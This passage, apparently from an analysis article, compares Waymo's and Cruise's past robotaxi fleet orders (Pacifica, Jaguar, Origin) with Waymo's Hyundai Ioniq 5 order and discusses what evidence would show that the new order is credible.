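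Money is also less of a constraint. Waymo had no outside investors until 2020, but in February 2026 it raised $16 billion, more than GM ever spent on Cruise.

The Ioniq 5 is already in mass production, which is a clear advantage over the Origin but less of one over the cars in Waymo's earlier orders. The Pacifica was an ordinary family minivan in 2018, and Waymo's order for it went unfilled even though Fiat Chrysler could presumably have built thousands more if Waymo had asked for them.

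Companies still announce large numbers of robotaxis before anyone has placed a firm order. Like Fiat Chrysler and Jaguar in 2018, Hyundai depends on one customer's expansion and has to share that customer with a competitor.

### Which promises came true?

Waymo's May 2025 plan to equip more than 2,000 extra Jaguars is the best example of a promise that a robotaxi company kept. Waymo gave itself about 20 months to slightly more than double its fleet of 1,500, and NHTSA's count suggests that it finished about seven months early. It already had the cars and years of experience running the same model without drivers, and its existing fleet was too small for its plans.

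None of this was true of the Pacifica order. Waymo had no paying riders, and the order had no end date and a target a hundred times the number of minivans Waymo already had. Cruise's plan for a million vehicles was even further from anything it had done, since in 2021 it was still running prototypes and had not yet charged for a ride.

Hyundai's order falls between these cases. Waymo has the passengers and the money, but it hasn't approved the Ioniq 5 for driverless use, and neither company has published a schedule. Waymo would remove one of the main differences from the successful Jaguar plan by approving the car, and another by announcing how many it will take in a single year, even if the number is fairly small. A promise of 3,000 Ioniq 5s in 2027, for example, would be better evidence than another mention of tens of thousands, because Waymo would have to plan its depots and its work in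 Mesa around it, and outsiders could check the result within months.

Hyundai's deliveries will also be useful evidence, though the cars may arrive well before they enter service. By May 2025, Waymo had received its last Jaguar but still had more than 2,000 to equip, which was more than it had on the road. It could accumulate Ioniq 5s in the same way while it finishes testing them. Several thousand cars waiting in Arizona would show that Waymo was willing to pay for them in advance, but would not prove that passengers want them.
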